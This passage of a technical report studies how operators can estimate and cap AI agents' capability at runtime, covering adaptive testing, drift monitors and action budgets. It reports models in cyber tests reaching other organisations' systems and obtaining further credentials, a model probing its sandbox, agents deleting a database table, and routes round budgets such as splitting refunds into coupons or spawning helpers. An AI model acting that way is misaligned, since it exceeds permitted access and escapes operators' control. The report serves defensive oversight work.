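Each tenfold increase in tokens then adds b points. If b is 12, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million adds 12 points, and adding another 12 requires going to 100 million. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that this can look like steady progress on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, even though the compute required rises exponentially. Simply retrying many times also tends to produce a nearly straight line on such a chart between scores of about 20% and 80%.

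The formula for repeated attempts shows how such a line can arise. Suppose a benchmark has 20 tasks at each of five levels of difficulty, and the agent's chances of success per attempt at those levels are 10%, 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. If it recognises its successes, it solves this many of the 100 tasks on average:

| Attempts at each task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 55 |
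| 10,000 | 75 |
| 100,000 | 93 |

Each tenfold increase in attempts lets the agent solve tasks at the next level of difficulty. The line flattens at the end because few unsolved tasks remain. If the agent had no chance on 40 of the tasks, the line would flatten at 60 instead, and only a change such as a new tool could raise it.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gained from larger budgets than evaluators typically use. The last column of the table gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

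| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

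The gain on TerminalBench looks small mainly because the budget grew by only a little over a third. On HealthBench, the models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only twelve tasks and varies widely between models.

On a separate set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the tests didn't establish their maximum hacking ability, which is one of the abilities an operator would most want to limit.

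The gain from a larger budget also varies between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving as their budgets grew. An operator who measured the effect of a tenfold budget increase on last year's model could badly underestimate its effect on this year's.

### More copies

An operator can also divide a token budget among several copies of an agent. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted the ten as successful if any of them solved the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, using ten short runs raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs.

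If ten copies of a system split a token budget equally, each copy may not get far enough to solve a hard mathematics problem, plausibly because such a problem needs a long run. The total number of tokens is therefore not enough to predict what a system can do.

Copies can also split a job instead of all attempting the same task. Suppose 1,000 agents each search a different part of a DNA database for 20 hours. Together they do 20,000 hours of work, which would take one agent more than two years.

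A database search is unusually easy to divide among agents. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, 1,000 agents finish it only about ten times as fast as one.

### One scale for every improvement

A limiter would be much simpler if all these improvements had an exchange rate. Compute-equivalent gain, which Davidson and colleagues proposed in the Epoch AI study, was an attempt to provide one. It compares an improvement with the extra training that would have had the same effect:

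1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, add the improvement and measure its score.
2. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score.
3. Divide C′ by C.

Toolformer beat GPT-3 in mathematics, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain there is more than 20. Its gain in translation is 1, which means no improvement. More pretraining tends to improve many abilities together, so no single amount of it would produce both results. An operator who treated Toolformer's tools as a twentyfold increase in training compute would greatly overestimate its translation ability. Averaging the two gains would underestimate its ability in mathematics and still overestimate its ability in translation.

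Improvements also interact. Minerva was a language model fine-tuned on carefully prepared scientific text. By one rough method, the estimated gain from this fine-tuning was 1,700 on a hard mathematics benchmark and 5 on an easier one. Adding majority voting, in which the model submits its most common answer, raised the first estimate to 1.2 million and the second to 6. Epoch AI considers some of these estimates implausibly high and suspects that the assumed relationship between compute and scores is wrong. Even so, the value of voting clearly varied greatly between the two benchmarks.

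The measure can't be used when no amount of extra training would let an unaided model do the task. For example, C′ doesn't exist for a text-only model asked to move liquid between test tubes. The estimates also depend on which models researchers compare. Epoch AI found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when it used data from more recent models. The Phronix results allow a looser comparison, since GPT-5.4 with a filled store matched GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on those 30 tasks.

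Suppose the research agent must find a dataset and then analyse it, with a 10% chance of success at each stage. If the stages are independent, its overall chance is 1%. Web search raises the first chance to 90%, and a code interpreter does the same for the second. Either tool alone raises the overall chance to 9%, but both together raise it to 81%. Web search therefore adds 8 percentage points for an agent without an interpreter and 72 for an agent with one.

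The operator could not give each tool a fixed number of points and add up the points. Testing every combination of tools would be exact, but it quickly becomes impractical because ten tools that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations.

Computing power is easier to increase gradually than most tools are. If each tenfold increase adds 12 points, doubling the computing allowance adds about 3.6. An operator whose barrier rule permits only a 2-point rise could increase the allowance by a little under half.

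A smoothly rising average score can still hide a jump in one dangerous ability. For example, if an attack takes at least 20 million tokens, an agent with a budget of 10 million cannot complete it. Raising the budget to 30 million might make success likely while adding only about 6 points to the agent's average score.

### Access that nobody meant to grant

An operator can plan for these gains only by knowing what the system is connected to. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In one case, a model obtained credentials that let it into a further system, so the mistake led to more access than the open connection alone provided.

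Anthropic took months to find all the incidents. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search missed another set of tests with the same problem, so Anthropic didn't discover a January incident until August. Throughout that time, a capability estimate based on the intended settings would have been for a system without internet access.

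Asking the model would not have settled the matter. One of the models spent significant time testing whether its internet connection was real, and at first concluded it was on a replica of the entire internet.

Good records help track changes people make on purpose. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host* (Jia, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which tools can be added or removed while an agent runs, and each change leaves a lasting record. Such a record would include the browser the operator connected on Wednesday, but not a network connection someone forgot to close.

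## Estimating capability while the system runs

A record of tools and permissions shows what changed in a system, but not how much its capability rose. Nobody has a sensor that measures capability directly during deployment. An operator could estimate it by giving the agent test tasks between jobs, grading its work on those jobs, or measuring how much its actions affect its surroundings.

### Test tasks that adapt to the answers

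Most questions in a fixed test are far too easy or far too hard for any one system, so they reveal little about it. Computerised adaptive testing avoids this by choosing each question in light of the previous answers. It needs a bank of questions whose difficulties and slopes the tester has already estimated with item response theory. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to medical questions, sets out the steps:

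1. The program asks a random question from the bank.
2. It estimates the model's ability from all the answers so far.
3. It picks the unused question that would add the most information at that estimate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it reaches a stopping point, such as a set number of questions.

The information from one question is a²p(1 − p), where a is the slope and p is the model's chance of answering correctly. It is highest when p is 50%. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, and that testing can stop once that error is small enough. With a slope of 1, one unit of ability is one logit. A question at p = 50% then adds 0.25, so sixteen of them add 4 and reduce the standard error to 0.5 logits. A question that the model gets right 98% of the time adds only about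 0.02.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive selection on WILD, a dataset of 65 models' answers to the same 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each trial, they used 55 models to estimate the properties of the questions and treated the other ten as new. After 16 well-chosen questions, their best method predicted a new model's accuracy on 112 unseen tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. After 128 questions, the error was below 6 percentage points.

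With GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables used 60 times as many tokens as one about world religions. Choosing questions by how much information they gave per token reduced the tokens needed to get the error below 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000, few enough that an operator could repeat the test often.

Asking eight times as many questions reduced the error by only about one point, although it should cut the standard error of an ability estimate by nearly two-thirds. Chance explains part of the remaining error. Krumdick and colleagues checked each prediction against 128 questions, so even a predictor with perfect probabilities could be off by up to about 3.5 points on average. The rest probably comes from strengths and weaknesses that a few ability scores don't capture, and asking more questions of the same kind won't remove it.

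WILD mostly contains short tasks with clear answers, and the main analysis leaves out reasoning models. A small check on Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no significant loss of accuracy when the model reasoned at length. Agentic tasks would take far more tokens to use as probes. Sixteen hacking tasks could take 40 million tokens at the AI Security Institute's cap of 2.5 million each.

Adding a tool makes the bank's difficulty estimates unreliable, because they come from models that answered under particular conditions. A code interpreter, for example, makes hard arithmetic easy but doesn't help with history questions, so the system's capability estimate then depends on which questions the program picks. To correct this, the operator would need to re-estimate the difficulties using many systems that have the same tool. An agent with memory may also save the answers, so the operator could use each question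 only once.

### Grading ordinary work

Grading the agent's real jobs requires no extra tasks, and it measures the system with its current tools and memory. Anthropic already measures task complexity, autonomy and success in real conversations with Claude. It found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that take humans longer, much as in METR's tests, so usage logs contain some information about ability.

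However, users decide which tasks the system gets. Anthropic (2026) found that people choose Opus, its most capable class of general-access model at the time, more often for higher-paid work. According to The Decoder, experienced users also succeed about four percentage points more often after statistical adjustments. An agent's success rate can therefore rise because different people started using it. It can also stay flat while ability rises, for example if the agent improves by one logit and its users respond with tasks that are one logit harder. The operator could correct for this by rating the difficulty of every task, but any systematic error in the ratings would carry over into the estimate.

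Ordinary work is also mostly easy for a system useful enough that people keep using it. Suppose the research agent succeeds at 98% of its jobs. A capability gain of half a logit would raise that to 98.8%, reducing failures from two in a hundred jobs to about one. Anthropic has Claude judge success by reading transcripts. A change of one percentage point in such a grader's error rate could affect the measured success rate more than the capability gain would.

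The sample is narrow too. The newsletter Latent Space reports that software engineering made up about half of the tool calls on Anthropic's programming interface, and the logs of a pure coding agent might contain nothing about biology. Jobs are also usually short. According to Anthropic's text, quoted on the website Ftrain, the 99.9th-percentile turn in its coding product lasts about 42 minutes, compared with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that the two aren't directly comparable. The horizon is measured in human working time, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

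Logs are most informative when they show the agent succeeding at a task well above its estimated level, because the estimate must then be too low. Such a success is a useful warning, but it comes only after the agent has used the ability.

### Influence is different from skill

Empowerment, a quantity from information theory, requires neither test tasks nor grades. It is the most information that an agent's actions can carry about later states:

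E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, S′ is the later state, and p(a) is how often the agent takes each action. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. With eight actions, empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, if they lead reliably to eight different states, and zero if they all lead to the same state.

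Empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all the ways an agent could choose its actions. Taking the maximum matters when one action has an unusual effect, as using a stolen password might. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent picks among them at random, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could take the odd action half the time and make the two outcomes equally likely.

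*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) presents a way to estimate a related quantity from records of an agent's observations and actions. The method averages over the actions the agent actually takes instead of finding the maximum, so its measure is closer to propensity than to capability. For example, an agent that held a password but never used it would score low.

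Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, converts text into lists of numbers and trains networks to pick out the true later observation from among decoys. One version receives only the current observation, and the other also receives the action. How much better the second version does is used to estimate how much information the action carries about the later observation. In two simple games where the researchers could calculate the true values directly, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with them.

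They then tested four models on copies of four kinds of website. On three, empowerment tracked task performance closely, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site there was no clear relationship, possibly because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. One Qwen model had high empowerment on the copy of Reddit but did badly at its tasks, because 40% of its runs went to external websites. In a separate test of retail customer service, smaller models had higher empowerment than larger ones because they invented invalid tool calls, which produced a wide variety of error messages.

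These failures show the difference between influence and skill. A ten-line script with administrator rights has enough influence to delete a company's files but very little skill. A model that can only write text might design a sophisticated attack while directly changing nothing except a document. Song and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment misses indirect influence on other agents' beliefs and decisions, which is how a document usually causes harm.

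Empowerment looks more promising as an alarm for new access. In one experiment, an agent had to find login details on a hidden page before it could start work, and GPT-4o with a short memory logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid details and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure is off by at least 0.094 bits, about a third of the first. EELMA also needs examples of what actions lead to, and it took 800 to 1,600 runs to get them in the simple games. An estimator trained on Tuesday's research agent would have no examples of what web access makes possible.

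### How long a change takes to detect

Suppose the operator knows the agent's earlier ability exactly and wants to know whether it has risen by half a logit. The 95% interval around the new estimate must then extend no more than 0.5 either way. With a slope of 1, this requires

1.96 / √(n·p(1 − p)) ≤ 0.5,

so the number of tasks n must be at least 15.4/(p(1 − p)).

| Success rate before | Success rate after a gain of half a logit | Tasks needed |
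|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 62 |
| 80% | 87% | 97 |
| 90% | 94% | 171 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 784 |

Adaptive testing tries to keep the agent near the top row, while ordinary work may leave it near the bottom one. Even these figures are optimistic, because if ability has risen by exactly half a logit, the estimate will cross the detection threshold only about half the time. Detecting the rise 80% of the time takes 126 tasks at a 50% success rate and 1,600 at 98%. If the operator must also estimate the earlier ability from an equal number of tasks, each estimate needs twice as many.

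How much capability half a logit represents depends on the tasks. On the curve fitted earlier to competition mathematics, half a logit is about two points on Epoch's index. On METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6, it multiplies the time horizon by about 2.3, which corresponds to roughly six index points.

If each task takes ten minutes and the agent does them one at a time, 62 tasks take more than ten hours and 784 take almost five and a half days. The operator could run 62 copies of the agent at once and finish the 62 tasks in ten minutes, using the same total number of tokens. But connecting a tool takes seconds, so the agent's capability can change before the first task is finished. If it changes halfway through the test, the result mixes the old system with the new one, and a gain of one logit would look like about half a logit.

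### Runs that disagree

The same system can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four close variants. The top five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8% when a group counted as correct only if the model was right on all sixteen tries, four for each variant.

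If each try had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all sixteen right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher because failures cluster on particular questions. Across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right in six runs, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

The top five models got at least one of the sixteen tries right in every group. They therefore score 100% if the operator counts the best result, about 97% if it counts the average, and about 86% if it counts only groups where all sixteen tries were right. A customer cares about consistency. For a limiter, the best result matters whenever the agent can retry without penalty, as when guessing a password. A single failure is then weak evidence that the agent lacks an ability, so a sensor has to run each task several times. Consistency matters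 more for an attack that fails at the first mistake.

This effect may be much larger or smaller for agents. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, built the exam from questions that at least one model had failed, and attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Their design does suggest that writing variants of old test questions is an easy way to get fresh ones. Among the twelve best models, failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others (the correlation within groups was 0.09 to 0.20). With correlations in that range, a test made of groups of four variants would need 27% to 60% more questions than a test of unrelated questions for the same precision.

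### Monitoring hidden risk and drift

Other runtime systems don't try to estimate capability and instead look for signs that an agent is becoming unsafe. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, present one called RiskGate, which allows an action x only if

S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε.

S(x) is called the agent's capacity, but it is mainly estimated as the probability that the action fits the agent's normal behaviour. B̂(x) is an estimated bound on risks that no single action reveals, and ε is a safety margin. The bound is the sum B̂(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x), where U(x) is uncertainty from drift in behaviour, SB(x) is unequal treatment of groups, and RG(x) is the gap between how an action looks by itself and what it does as part of a sequence. For example, five transfers of $4,800 can each pass a $5,000 approval threshold while together moving $24,000.

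RiskGate also tracks a single number, the Viability Index (VI). It is a weighted average of the remaining margins for drift (weight 0.5), fairness (0.3) and the stability of RiskGate's own learned thresholds (0.2). The software fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the slope b is negative, it predicts that the index will reach zero after

t* = −VI/b.

A controller tightens the thresholds when the index falls below 0.3, when t* gets too short, or when any margin runs out. It can't loosen them again without a person, and it stops the agent if it can't tighten them further.

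A capability limiter would need a similar loop, with an estimate, a margin, a forecast and an action. One of Marín and Chaudhary's examples shows how the single number can fail. An agent that screens loan applications gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. At operation 300 the index is 0.760 and is falling by 0.000624 per operation, so t* is about 1,219 operations. But the fairness margin would enter its warning zone after about 157 operations and run out after about 181. The average stays high because the other two margins are healthy. Similarly, a total capability score can be low even when one ability is dangerous, if the other three are weak.

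This forecast overestimates the time left, which can make an alarm go off too late, although Marín and Chaudhary call it conservative. In the example, a separate check on the gap between groups triggers the intervention. Marín and Chaudhary suggest forecasting each margin separately, which would fix the overestimate.

RiskGate has no measured results yet, and both of its worked examples run the equations on assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary cite a 42% drop in agents' task success, with a median onset after 73 interactions, but this comes from a simulation of 847 workflows by another researcher, Rath. The reductions in drift of 51.9% to 81.5% come from the same simulation and apply to Rath's countermeasures, not to RiskGate.

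*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes monitoring an agent's written reasoning by comparing it with a baseline of approved examples. The paper tests the idea only in a simulation of 17 agents. In that simulation, one common way of setting the alarm threshold wrongly flagged about 90% of the highest-risk agents whose reasoning had not drifted. The false alarms disappeared when the calibration used the same statistic and sample sizes as the live monitor.

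### Why drift is not a gain in capability

RiskGate measures drift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the agent's recent mix of actions with a reference mix. Suppose the research agent's tool calls are normally 70% searches, 20% file reads and 10% program runs. If the mix changes to 50%, 30% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.13 bits, well above the threshold of 0.085 bits in Marín and Chaudhary's examples. But the mix may have changed only because the agent received a different kind of request that week.

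Capability can also rise without any drift. With ten times the computing time, the agent might make the same mix of calls but get better answers. If it has found a password but not yet used it, its record of actions may look normal.

Ban, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-to-Capability*, tested how changes in agents' behaviour relate to improvement in the board game Gomoku. One agent, Reflexion, wrote itself notes after each game. With the notes, it chose a different move in 60% to 78% of positions. But two runs without notes also differed in 47% of positions, so much of the apparent change was random variation.

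On positions from real games, the share of good moves rose from 8.0% to between 9.2% and 10.3%, but only because Reflexion made fewer illegal moves. Among its legal moves, the share of good ones didn't improve in any of the 12 comparisons, so it had not become better at choosing between them. Ban and colleagues conclude that no capability had formed. That seems too strict, since an agent that breaks the rules less often can achieve more.

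Another agent, Voyager, had learned to build a row of four stones with both ends open, and did so in all 20 of its test games. It never played the winning fifth stone, because a script that called its skills gave priority to blocking the opponent. A monitor would have detected new skills and new behaviour in a system that still couldn't complete a winning row. A small correction to the script might make those skills usable, though, so an operator shouldn't dismiss them.

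### The error, delay and coverage a barrier needs

For a barrier condition, the operator needs an upper bound on the current capability. A sensor provides only a past reading, Ĉ, and the operator has to add an allowance for everything that could make the true value higher:

C ≤ Ĉ + e + r·d + J

Here e is the largest amount by which the reading Ĉ could be too low, including any shortfall from under-elicitation. The time since the reading is d, the fastest rate of gradual improvement is r, and the largest sudden gain possible in that time is J. If the limit is L, the barrier rule permits a rise of at most α(L − Ĉ − e − r·d − J).

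In the earlier example, the limit is 100, the reading is 80 and α = 0.2. Suppose the error is at most 6 points, the test takes ten hours, and capability can rise by half a point an hour. The remaining margin is 100 − 80 − 6 − 5 = 9, so the rule permits a rise of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points. If the agent could also gain 10 points from an unapproved tool, the margin would be −1, and the filter would have to block every upgrade.

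The error bound also has to hold at every check. With a 95% interval, the true value lies above the upper end 2.5% of the time, or in 18 of the 720 hourly checks in a month. To keep the chance of any such miss in a month to 1%, the operator would need about 281 tasks per check instead of 62, if the agent succeeds half the time. Measuring ten dangerous abilities separately would take about 350 tasks for each, or 3,500 an hour. These figures assume independent, normally distributed errors. They don't account for under-elicitation, which extra tasks don't reduce, or for abilities that nobody thought to test.

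The operator can avoid most of the delay for planned changes by testing a copy of the agent with the new tool before giving the tool to the deployed agent. A ten-hour test is then inconvenient rather than dangerous, as long as the deployed agent stays the same in the meantime. The operator can't run this test in advance for a password that the agent finds by itself. To keep J small, the operator has to restrict what the agent can reach and do between readings.

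## Budgets on actions, resources and irreversible effects

An operator who can't measure the research agent's capability can still count what the agent uses and changes. A budget is a fixed allowance that each action draws on, and the agent can't act further once the allowance runs out. The allowance might cover tokens, dollars or irreparable damage.

### Average costs and hard stops

Reinforcement learning researchers have long worked with budgets. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) credits the standard framework, the constrained Markov decision process, to Altman in 1999. Each action earns a reward and may also incur a cost. The learner looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost within a budget d:

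E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here c₁ is the cost of the first step, c_T is the cost of the last, and E means the average over many runs. Suppose d is $100. A policy that costs nothing in 99 runs out of 100 and $10,000 in the other has an average cost of $100, so it satisfies the constraint. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can meet its budget on average and still take isolated unsafe actions.

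A barrier condition has to hold at every step. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys methods that similarly keep the cost of each step under a hard limit. But a limit on each step doesn't control the total. A limit of $10 per step would allow a thousand steps at $9 each, for a total of $9,000.

Operators usually want to limit the actual total in each run. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) mentions research on enforcing this limit by halting the process when a budget runs out. If b is the remaining budget, an action that would use c of it goes ahead only if c ≤ b, and b then falls by c.

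This is a barrier rule with h = b and α = 1, and it avoids most of the problems of a barrier on capability. The operator's software keeps the balance, so it can read the balance without error. The balance falls only when the software approves an action, so refusing every action keeps it constant. However, the software still needs the amount each action will deduct, or at least a maximum, before the action happens.

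A hard stop can still leave a task half finished. Suppose an agent has $20 left, and a data migration costs $15 to start and another $10 to finish. The agent can afford to start the migration but not to finish it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) addresses this by adding the remaining budget to the state and computing in advance whether it is enough to finish safely. The software can then rule out the $15 step before the agent takes it.

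### Tokens, money and time

Tokens, money and time are the easiest to count, because the software that runs an agent can meter them directly. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage computer clusters. Each agent and session has budgets for tool calls, tokens, spending and the number of changes it may make in a given period. All actions pass through one gateway, which also holds changes to live systems until a person approves them.

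An agent is poorly suited to tracking its own budget. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to predict, at each step, how much more budget they would need. The correlation between an agent's general strength and its awareness of its budget was only about 0.35. An agent that wanted to exceed its budget would also have a reason to miscount what it had used.

An agent could get around its budget by starting ten helpers, each with a full budget. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, prevent this by requiring that delegated budgets together stay within the parent agent's budget, and they found no violations in their tests. *Bounded Agents* (2026) sets six ceilings at the start of a session, including ceilings on computing cost, irreversible effects and the total "blast radius" of the agents' actions. The surrounding infrastructure tracks usage against these ceilings,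 which can be lowered but not raised when one agent hands work to another.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that shutting an agent down, the simplest response to an empty budget, may discard learned strategies and unfinished plans. It recommends predicting how much the agent will use and intervening before the budget runs out. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, built software that takes a similar approach. If an agent has used a lot of resources without saving any work, the software steers it towards producing a draft, checkpoint or partial result. In their evaluation, the full set of controls intervened on 94.8% of events that broke a policy, while agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks.

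An agent doesn't have to stop when its budget runs out. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose giving an agent a small set of permissions and letting it lease more against a budget that refills over time. When the budget runs out, the agent returns to its original permissions, which still let it do ordinary work.

A token budget also limits capability to some extent, since more computing power lets an agent solve harder tasks. But it is a poor guide to what the agent will change. Suppose two agents each have 100,000 tokens. One uses 99,000 of them to read research papers and write a summary. The other uses 2,000 to look around a company's systems, then deletes its customer database with a one-line command, leaving about 98% of its budget unused.

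### A price for each action

To tell those two agents apart, the operator has to charge for the effects of their actions. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, borrows a method from insurance. Each action with outside effects carries a toll, which is the extra risk it creates compared with a safer alternative:

toll(a) = ρ(L_a) − ρ(L₀)

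L_a is the eventual loss if the agent takes action a, and L₀ is the loss if it takes the safe default instead. The safe default serves the same purpose with less commitment, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The contract fixes it in advance, so nobody can pick a default that makes the toll look small. The function ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single amount, and Chen's standard choice is

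ρ(L) = (1/γ)·ln E[e^(γL)].

This gives extra weight to severe losses, and the weight increases with γ. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $5,000 and its safe default loses nothing. The average loss is $50, but the toll is about $906 with γ = 0.001 per dollar and about $65 with γ = 0.0001. The operator's attitude to risk can therefore change the toll by a factor of 14, even if everyone agrees on the probabilities.

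Calculating each action's exact toll would take too long, so the software uses an upper estimate. If the estimate fits the remaining budget, the action goes ahead and the budget falls by that amount. Otherwise, the software blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. Chen proves that if all the estimates are at least as high as the exact tolls with probability 1 − δ, the tolls of the executed actions total no more than the original budget with at least that probability.

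The proof is short, and nearly all the difficulty is in getting estimates that are high enough. A common statistical method for this assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. Chen acknowledges that this assumption generally fails when the agent's choices depend on the estimates. For example, it would fail for an agent that looks for actions whose estimates are too low.

Chen also rejects the stronger claim that tolls always lead to better outcomes. If the agent has no safer way to do the job, it refuses. The tolls could also push it towards something worse elsewhere.

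### Quote, bind, commit

A companion paper by Chen (2026), *Insuring Every Action*, turns the theory into working software. The language model never gets direct access to the database or payment system. It can only propose an action, which then goes through these steps:

1. Quote. The software identifies the action and its safe default, and estimates a reserve, a cautious amount to set aside for possible losses.
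2. Bind. If the reserve fits the remaining budget, the software sets it aside and issues a permit. If not, it uses the safe default or asks a person.
3. Commit. The software checks that the permit still matches the action and the current data before carrying out the action.

How much of the budget an action uses depends partly on which of seven classes it belongs to. Reading data, adding data and making small payments use none. The safe default for a change to existing data is a preview of the change, and for a deletion it is a note in a log. Large payments become drafts for approval, and commitments to outside parties go to a person.

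Under Chen's coverage guarantee, total losses stay within total reserves throughout a run with probability at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds if the probabilities that individual reserves are too small add up to at most α. If α = 5% is split equally across 100 actions, each reserve must be large enough 99.95% of the time. Checking that would take a lot of data on rare losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which maps agents' behaviour to the losses that insurers need to price, notes that cyber insurance already has to work with sparse incident data.

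Chen tested the software on a simulated refund desk with five scenarios and invented losses, including a penalty for refusing legitimate requests. The table's second column shows how much of the agent's proposed activity went ahead, weighted by how consequential each action was.

| Budget | Activity allowed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | $13 |
| 200 | 40% | $42 |
| 400 | 63% | $52 |
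| 700 | 77% | $147 |
| 1,000 | 100% | $302 |

The average loss without any budget was also $302, so a budget large enough to allow everything gave no protection. Raising the budget from 200 to 400 allowed more activity with little added loss, which suggests that a well-chosen budget can be a good trade-off between activity and loss. But the operator needs something like this table to find that range, and five invented scenarios are a weak guide to a real refund desk.

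With databases, the change was more sudden. Chen replayed 360 recorded runs in which agents could delete a table. At a budget of 6,250, no run deleted it, and the average loss was $227. Raising the budget to 6,500 let 53% of runs delete it and increased the average loss to $947, close to the roughly $1,075 without a budget. Most of the risk came from one expensive action, deleting the table, so the budget's main effect was to block or allow that action.

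Chen also ran three models live on two database tasks. With a budget of 500, none of the 30 runs caused a loss, which is unsurprising because the harmful actions far exceeded that budget. With a budget of 6,500, the two OpenAI models deleted an important table in all five of their runs, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the outcome under the same budget can depend on what the model tends to do.

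### Ten coupons and one refund

Assessing each action separately creates a loophole. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needs a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 blocks it. But $50 coupons count as small payments, which don't use any of the budget, so an agent can give away the same $500 by issuing ten of them.

The remedy is to price the running total. If E is the amount the agent has already given away within one account, Chen sets the total reserve at

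Φ(E) = 1.5 × max(0, E − 50).

The charge for each new action is the increase in Φ. The charge for the first coupon is still zero, but the other nine are charged 75 each, for a total of 675, the same as the refund. Chen proves that this works however an action is split, because the charges always add up to the final value of Φ minus its starting value.

Checking coupons against the budget one at a time still lets some through. Seven coupons use 450 of the budget of 500, so the agent could give away $350 before the software stopped it. Chen therefore has the software calculate how much of the budget the whole bundle would use before allowing any of it. This requires the software to recognise that the coupons belong together.

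The theorem also applies only within what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, such as one merchant's payments to one customer over a set period. An agent that spreads the coupons over ten customers, or works through another agent, could cross that boundary. Someone has to decide which actions are counted together, and a clever agent could look for combinations that nobody anticipated.

Misclassifying a single action can be just as serious. In another test, the agent sent a command to delete a table through a general-purpose database tool. The software classified the command as an ordinary outside commitment, counted it as 230 against the budget instead of the 1,000 for a deletion, and let it through. Chen fixed this by having the software check the command itself, but the fix covers only the patterns in the test.

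### Effects that nobody can undo

Some actions should use up a large share of the budget mainly because they can't be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into four classes. Some leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file. Others have an exact inverse, such as renaming a file. A third class can be reversed only with some compensation, such as a booking that may carry a cancellation fee. The fourth class can't be reversed at all, such as publishing a secret.

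These classes leave out the cost of recovery. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) calls an action reversible within a budget k if undoing it costs at most k, even in the worst case. If restoring a deleted table from a backup could cost up to $200, the deletion is reversible within a budget of $500 but not $100. An agent could go ahead with actions that are cheap to reverse and ask a person about the rest.

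Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, combine this idea with a shared account for a whole fleet of agents. The charge for an action is the loss that would remain after every refund and repair, set high enough to cover the actual loss 95% of the time in the main experiment. The process has four steps:

1. An agent proposes an action. The software, not the agent, decides what type of action it is, and charges anything it doesn't recognise at the most expensive matching rate.
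2. The software checks the accounts of the agent, its project and the company that owns it. If the charge would overdraw any of them, it refuses.
3. If all three have room, it reserves the charge in all of them at once, so that two agents can't spend the same money.
4. When the action takes effect, the reservation becomes a permanent charge. If the agent cancels, the software releases it.

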